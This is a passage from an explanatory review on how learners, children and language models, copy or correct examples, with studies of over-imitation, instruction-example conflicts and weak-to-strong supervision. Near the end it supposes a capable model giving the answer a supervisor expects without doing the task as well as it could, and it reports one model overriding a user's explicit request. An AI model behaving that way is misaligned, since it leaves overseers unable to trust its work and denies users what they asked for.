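The 73% is the hardest figure to reconcile with the original explanation. These infants had spent longer with an adult who couldn't use her hands, so they had more reason to discount the head touch, but most of them copied it. The effect of the smiling faces was not statistically significant.

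*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes another rival account, in which infants copy the movements their own bodies can make. An infant has to lean on both hands to bend that far forward, so an adult with her hands on the table is easier to copy. The paper's two studies, with 63 children in total, found no significant difference in copying between visible and covered hands. About half of the children copied the head touch in one study and 42% in the other. However, the adult did not pretend to be cold, so the children may not have understood why she had covered her hands.

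Király and colleagues now also think that the original explanation was incomplete, because it doesn't explain why an infant with free hands would copy an awkward method. They propose that infants treat a demonstration addressed to them as a lesson. Much of what people know about tools is hard to work out alone, so it is useful to learn an unexplained step from someone who seems to be teaching it. In their first experiment, every infant lit the lamp by hand before trying anything else, so the ones who copied already knew an easier way. Only three of them copied the movement exactly, using their foreheads, while others used their mouths, noses or cheeks, keeping the instruction to use the head but not the specific part. In a further test, the adult's head stopped just short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and only one infant in 14 copied the movement.

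Most of these groups had 13 to 18 infants, so a few children could change any of the percentages considerably. The experiments also don't establish how infants decide. The principle about choice is still useful for designing robots. Someone using a joystick has to pause to change modes, so the robot should leave out the pauses. But if someone guides the arm by hand around a laptop when the direct path is open, the robot should probably keep the detour.

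### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared how 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four respond to demonstrated steps that have no effect. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The first step was useless because a barrier under the top hole kept the stick away from the reward. One box was opaque and hid the barrier, while another was clear, so the barrier was visible. The table shows the median share of the learners' pokes that went into the top hole.

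| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did and mostly dropped it when they could, which is close to what a sensible learner would do. Those that started with the clear box seem to have remembered that the top hole led nowhere. The children copied the step whether or not they could see the barrier, even though the experimenter had told them to get the reward however they liked and had left the room.

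Psychologists call this over-imitation and disagree about its cause. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes one account, in which children mistakenly believe the useless steps are necessary. That can't be the full explanation, because preschool children in a study by Kenward, cited by Király and colleagues, copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary. The children seemed to regard them as the proper way to do the task. Horner and Whiten suggest that repeating the demonstration three times made the useless step look intentional. In an earlier study by Want and Harris, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a wrong action, and three-year-olds left that action out.

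Adults also copy useless steps. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, and an assistant posing as a visitor opened it with some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every useless step, unaware that they were in an experiment. Nobody was teaching them, so the idea that people copy unexplained steps only from a teacher may hold for infants but not for older people. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans (Homo Sapiens) Best Explained as the Result of an Evolved Conformist Bias?* notes that adults copy useless actions even more faithfully than preschool children.

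A few extra pokes with a stick take almost no effort, while leaving out a necessary step could mean missing the reward. Habitual copying may therefore be a good policy for people who constantly meet tools and customs they don't understand.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A learner can make this comparison explicitly. Let q be the probability that an oddity is deliberate, in the sense that the person the learner serves wants it kept. Let D be the cost of dropping an oddity that should have stayed, and C the cost of copying one that was a mistake. Then

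expected cost of copying = (1 − q) × C

expected cost of correcting = q × D

Suppose the probability q that the oddity is deliberate is 30%, the loss C from wrongly copying it is 2, and the loss D from wrongly dropping it is 10. The expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for copying and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for dropping, so the learner should copy the oddity even though it is probably a mistake. With these losses, copying is better whenever q is above C / (C + D) = 2/12, or about 17%.

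In other tasks, copying a mistake does more harm than removing something intentional. When a coding agent finds what looks like a security flaw in existing code, copying a real flaw might do 10 units of harm and removing a deliberate feature only 2. The threshold then rises to 10/12, so the agent should copy the pattern only if it is more than 83% sure that the pattern is deliberate.

The learner can estimate q with Bayes' rule, and the experiments with children suggest what evidence to use. Whether the demonstrator knows more than the learner is useful evidence. The chimpanzees copied most when they couldn't see how the box worked. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that children consider a person's age, familiarity and trustworthiness when deciding whom to copy. According to *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation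 in children*, earlier failure also makes children copy more useless steps, which is reasonable if they learn from failing how little they know.

Consistency matters too, but it rules out only slips, not systematic errors. A learner has more reason to keep a consistent oddity if the demonstrator is an expert, or if several people who learned the job separately all do it. It also has more reason to keep an oddity that took extra effort and the demonstrator could easily have avoided.

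Sometimes the learner can both get the result its own way and copy the demonstrated method, as the infants did when they lit the lamp by hand and then with their heads. This works only if the two methods don't interfere with each other. A robot, for example, can't pick up a cup by the handle and by the rim at the same time.

### When asking is better

A learner that can ask the demonstrator has a third option. If asking carries a penalty of 1 and always gets a true answer, and the other penalties stay at 10 and 2, the choices compare as follows.

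| Chance that the oddity is deliberate | Cost of copying | Cost of correcting | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1 | Correct |
| 15% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 30% | 1.4 | 3 | 1 | Ask |
| 60% | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | Copy |

Asking is best when q is between 10% and 50%. Outside that range, the learner is sure enough, or the likely mistake minor enough, that asking would add more loss than it prevents. A question can reduce the expected loss by at most 1.67, which is the expected loss from either copying or correcting at the 17% threshold.

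The answer also has to be reliable. If the demonstrator answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking at q = 30% has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × (3 + 1.4) = 1.44, slightly more than copying. Wrong answers are especially likely when the errors are systematic. A pupil asked whether they meant to write 52 − 37 = 25 will say yes. A better question would be about the goal, such as whether adding 25 to 37 should give 52.

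### Do models know when to ask?

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test this choice. A model reads instructions for stacking coloured blocks, some of which leave out a colour or a number. An instruction might call for three blue blocks and then "two blocks" beside them, where the natural guess is that the two are also blue. Such guesses are always right for one speaker, Pia, who leaves out only what a listener can work out. For the other speaker, Lisa, they are right for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions, and the model is told the right answer after every turn.

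A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. If a guess is right with probability p, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points if the model then builds correctly, so asking is better than guessing only when p is below 75%. The best policy is to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never to ask Pia.

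| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this policy. GPT-5.1 hardly asked anything, while Gemini asked both speakers about almost every gap. Under the scoring rule, the scores work out to about 184 points for GPT-5.1, 166 for Gemini and 225 for Claude. A builder that always made the natural guess, never asked and made no other errors would have scored 240, and one that also asked at the right times would have scored 340. Gemini had the second-best accuracy but the lowest score, because it lost points by asking so many questions whose answers it could have guessed. Some of the lost points were unrelated to asking, since Gemini still got 14% of the structures wrong after filling nearly every gap.

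In a separate experiment without questions, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, the largest difference among the three models. GPT-5.1 evidently detected that Lisa was unreliable, but it never asked her a question in the game. Claude's ratings differed by only 0.1.

Bila and colleagues contrast the models with people, who questioned Lisa more often than they questioned Pia. Among the 40 participants who asked at least one question, questions came up in 37% of Lisa's turns and 28% of Pia's. This 9-point difference is slightly larger than Claude's, which works out at 5 points (48% against 43%). The people also had less reason to ask, because nobody answered their questions, and half of the full sample never asked any.

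The game tests gaps in instructions rather than odd steps in examples. It also states the penalty for asking a question, whereas a person who uses a coding agent rarely says how annoying an interruption would be. In a pilot version with no penalty, the models asked about nearly every gap, so they do respond to the penalty. They had more trouble taking the speaker into account. When asked to compare the two speakers in the confidence experiment, all three models correctly described Pia as easier to follow, but wrongly described Lisa as leaving out information more often. Both left out the same amount, but a listener could fill Pia's gaps more safely.

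## How should behaviour be specified by example?

People who write examples for a model can remove some ambiguity by stating what they require and checking the examples for accidental features. Language model developers publish advice on how to do this, and recent experiments show where that advice may not be enough.

### What developers advise

Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of a reply. It recommends examples that resemble the real task and vary enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". It also recommends putting markers around the examples so that Claude can tell them apart from instructions. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* likewise says that a model picks up the pattern in a handful of examples, and recommends showing a diverse range of inputs.

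Neither guide explains what a model will do if one of the examples is wrong. The closest advice is for OpenAI's older o1 and o3 models. In *OpenAI reasoning models*, Willison quotes the company's suggestion to try a prompt without examples first, and its warning that examples that conflict with the instructions may produce poor results.

Anthropic also recommends giving reasons. For instance, a writer can explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, instead of just forbidding them. Given this reason, a model can also avoid emoji, which the original rule did not mention.

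Some requirements are easier to show than to explain. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends giving the model a reference image for visual work because images can include details that are "hard to describe in words". For code, it recommends describing a project's conventions and any behaviour that other software relies on. Such a description could help an agent tell a convention from a flaw, which Sun's coding agents often failed to do.

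OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. When instructions conflict, a model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. The ranking does not settle a conflict between an instruction and an example in the same message, where OpenAI's prompting guide suggests putting them, because both have the same authority.

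*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic argues that models need to know the reasons behind a request to apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours, partly because they make a model more predictable. Both documents describe intended behaviour, so experiments are needed to show how the models behave.

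### When instructions and examples conflict

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested 13 models in conversations where the instruction and the examples disagreed. The user might begin by asking for "USA" as the answer to every question. The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 exchanges in which the model appeared to have answered "EU", and asked a new question. Other conversations required a full reply; for example, the user asked for translations into Russian, but the earlier replies were in French.

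The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over conversations of all lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |
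| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |

Across the 13 models without reasoning, the averages were 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for full replies. Three contrary exchanges were enough to make seven of the 13 models abandon the fixed phrase at least half the time. Models were also more likely to follow an instruction that agreed with their training. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to fixed phrases such as "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but to phrases such as "The earth is flat" only 6%.

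Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it, but it could also lead a model to misjudge what the user wanted. After 43 French translations, Hermes-4 identified the user's request for Russian but concluded that it was probably a mistake and replied in French. The earlier French replies were much weaker evidence of the user's wishes than the request itself, because the assistant had written them, although a user who wanted Russian would probably have complained by then. In another conversation, Hermes-4 correctly concluded that it should answer "USA" but then answered "EU".

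Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, reasoning helped GPT-5.5 obey an instruction to ignore the meaning supplied for a word, but it made two Qwen3 models use that meaning almost regardless of the instructions.

The order of the prompt may explain part of Camassa and Shiller's result, because the examples always came after the instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that when two instructions in a realistic prompt conflicted, models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Repeating an important rule after the examples might therefore help, though that study did not test examples.

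A single sentence can undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to interpret one word as another, using 870 word pairs. When told that "letter" means "mouse", the model might complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of such answers from 0% to 59%. Adding one sentence that used "mouse" normally, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made "mouse" the more likely answer again. The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction.

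However, the instruction covered only how to interpret a word, not which word to write, so the model may have misapplied it. The ordinary sentence could have corrected that misunderstanding. Goworek and Dubossarsky also tested only one model, without reasoning.

### Five customer-service replies

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days and wants a model to answer its customers. The owner copies five replies from old emails into a prompt, without any instructions. The replies concern a coat, a mug, a blanket, some boots and a pair of headphones. All five are polite and begin "We're so sorry for the trouble", although nothing has gone wrong and the customers have only asked about returns. The reply about the headphones mistakenly says that the refund period is 60 days.

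| What the replies contain | What the owner intended | What else a learner could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A polite tone in all five | A requirement | That politeness is one employee's habit |
| The same apology in all five | Nothing, since it is a habit | That every reply must begin with it, or that the shop is usually at fault |
| 30 days in four replies | The rule for all goods | That the rule covers only clothes and household goods |
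| 60 days for the headphones | 30 days | That headphones, or all electronics, have a longer period |

The apology and the polite tone both appear in every reply, so even a hundred similar emails would not show that the owner wants one and not the other.

The wrong refund period looks easier to identify because it appears only once, but the four correct replies are less help than they seem. Suppose one shop in ten has a 60-day period for electronics. An employee of such a shop would write "60 days" for headphones 95% of the time, and an employee of any other shop would write it by mistake 1% of the time. The probability that the longer period is real is then

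(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

The replies about the coat, mug, blanket and boots don't change this figure, because they would mention 30 days in either kind of shop. The wrong sum in the addition prompt was easier to discount because the reader already knew how to add, whereas the model has no independent knowledge of this shop's refund period. Jiao and colleagues make a similar distinction between examples that contradict a model's prior knowledge and examples that contradict one another.

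*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when a worked example shares a lot of wording with a new question, reasoning models often treat the two as the same problem. They may copy the example's steps and even its conclusion. If the example is about headphones, a customer who asks about headphones is therefore the most likely to get the wrong answer.

### Revising the examples

The owner can begin by stating the task: answer politely, allow refunds on all goods for 30 days, and apologise only when the shop has made a mistake. The next table shows revised examples to go with this instruction.

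| Customer's message | What the example contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to return a coat bought last week | A reply that accepts the return and gives the 30-day limit | Shows an ordinary return without an apology |
| Wants to return headphones after 45 days | A reply that politely declines | Shows that electronics have the same limit |
| Asks when the shop opens | A reply that gives the hours in one line | Varies the subject and length |
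| Received a broken mug | A reply that apologises and offers a replacement | Shows when to apologise |
| Wants to return boots that do not fit | A reply with a needless apology, marked as faulty, then the same reply without it | Shows that the apology is the fault |

Nguyen and colleagues found that a specific, reliable description of a task can replace many demonstrations, which is direct evidence for stating the task. Their evidence comes from predicting numbers, though, and experiments in which examples conflict with an instruction show that the examples can override it. The owner should therefore correct the 60 days in the example instead of relying on the instruction to overrule it.

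Marking an error is useful when the owner has to keep the original text, for example because the prompt includes a real transcript. A note beside the 60 days could give the correct period. The evidence for such notes is direct but limited. Labelling harmful answers as bad examples stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from imitating them, while confidence marks beside individual labels helped a small model only modestly.

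Camassa and Shiller also warned six models that the earlier replies would be artificial and told them to follow the instruction once those replies stopped. Five of the six then followed the instruction more often. The rate rose from 14% to 54% for the smaller Gemma 3 model, but only from 7% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Llama 3.3 it fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute this fall to noise, but it seems too large for that, since they ran 15 trials at each of several conversation lengths.

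Developers advise varying the features of examples that do not matter, and some indirect evidence supports this. In a follow-up test, Camassa and Shiller replaced the identical contrary replies with varied passages about animals or geography. GPT-5.2 then followed the instruction 79% to 94% of the time, compared with 10% when every earlier reply was "EU". Gemma 3 27B improved from 8% to about 41%, but Llama 3.3 got worse. By contrast, having to read each question and answer with one of two words made little difference. This suggests that the apology, which is the same in every reply, is especially easy to copy. None of these studies tested whether varying the examples stops a model from copying an accidental habit.

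People vary their demonstrations in a similar way when they mean to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked people to move across a grid of coloured tiles. Those who only had to do the task took efficient routes, while those who had to show it to somebody took detours that revealed which colours were safe, such as crossing several safe colours and looping at the boundaries between them. The people who wrote the owner's old emails were doing their jobs, not showing when an apology is needed, so the emails don't include the cases that would make this clear.

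The evidence for including a bad reply among the examples is mixed. Pairs of wrong and right solutions helped models with mathematics, but pairs of wrong and right labels made classification worse. The model may also copy a quoted mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires*, describing a failed call in general terms reduced repetition by small agents, while an instruction not to repeat it had no overall effect. Anthropic advises writers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. One bad reply, marked as bad, may be worth trying for a fault that is hard to describe, but a plain instruction should be enough to prevent a needless apology.

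A good test uses a new question to which copying and intent give different answers. Here are three for the shop.

| Test question | A model that copies the original replies | A model that follows the owner's intent |
|---|---|---|
| Can I return a radio after 45 days? | Says yes, if it has inferred a longer period for electronics | Says no |
| Do you sell gift cards? | Apologises | Does not apologise |
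| Why did you send me the wrong size? | Apologises | Apologises |

The last question would catch a model that had learned never to apologise, though it does not separate copying from intent. The owner should ask questions of each kind many times, because one good answer proves little. If a model still apologises needlessly in 10% of its replies, a single test has a 10% chance of catching the fault, while 20 independent tests have a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

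OpenAI recommends running such tests before changing a prompt that is in use, and repeating them when switching models. Asking the model how it will behave is a poor substitute. Llama 3.3 predicted it would follow Camassa and Shiller's instructions 14% of the time, but followed them 93% of the time.

### When nobody can mark the errors

The shop's owner knows the refund period and can correct examples that get it wrong, but someone who supervises a model on work beyond their own ability may not know which of their examples are wrong, so they cannot correct them or write a reliable test. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No person could reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted.

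Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, studied a version of this problem with a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a stronger model, the student, on those labels. To find out what the student could have achieved, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure of success was

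share of the gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72%, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 80%. The student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training computation differed by a factor of up to about ten million.

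| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

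Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, because their earlier training had already taught them much of what they needed to know about the tasks. The labels mainly had to indicate which task to do, as in task recognition. Results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train their chatbots.

Burns and colleagues wanted students to pick up what the supervisor was aiming at without copying its errors. For this they added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. In simplified form, the loss for one example is

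loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own answer

where α sets how much the student trusts itself. Suppose there are two possible labels and the student disagrees with the supervisor. If the mismatch is the negative logarithm of a label's probability, and the student's own answer stays fixed, the loss is smallest when the student gives that answer a probability of α. With α at 0.75, the student would keep its answer at 75% confidence. With α at 0.25, it would switch to the supervisor's label.

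With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this term raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability. The method in effect strengthens the student's prior, so it also reinforces the student's mistakes. If the shop really did allow 60 days for headphones, a student confident that the limit was 30 would learn to ignore the owner.

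Ordinary fine-tuning taught students some of their supervisors' errors. When students were much more capable than their supervisors, they often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted the faulty labels more closely. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised Burns and colleagues. They suggest that a small model's errors may be hard for another model to learn. Human errors could be easier to learn, especially if they are systematic.

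They also tested weak labels in prompts, which is closer to what someone writing examples does. On seven sets of language questions, they gave students five examples labelled by a weak model. The students did worse than with correct labels. For the largest students, though, the prompts worked about as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, but not as well as fine-tuning with the confidence term.

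Five examples give a model little opportunity to learn a supervisor's habits. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time, a five-example prompt will contain 1.25 wrong labels on average, and 24% of such prompts will contain none. Seeing so few errors may protect a model from copying them, but it also makes success with five examples weak evidence of how the model would do with hundreds.

Supervising more capable models could be harder than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. The students' training data included text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for work that people cannot do. Future models will also have learned a lot about how people think, so they may easily predict what a human supervisor would say, including any mistakes. A model that gave the predicted answer would satisfy its supervisor without doing the task as well as it could.

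Later theoretical work supports some of these findings. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main limits come from the quality of the supervisor and from the training objective, and that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels. For tasks with numerical answers, it also proves that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

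If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement between supervisor and student is 3, the student's error is at most 7. Disagreement is easy to measure without knowing the right answers, so this bound would be a useful check if the assumptions held. Without them, a student may disagree because it is wrong and the supervisor is right.

Burns and colleagues mention the alternative of using examples only of problems easy enough for the supervisor to label reliably, and relying on the model to extend what it learns to harder ones. This would keep most errors out of the examples, but several rules may fit the easy problems and give different answers on the hard ones. For example, a learner shown only sums below ten could not tell ordinary addition from a rule that drops the carried digit.
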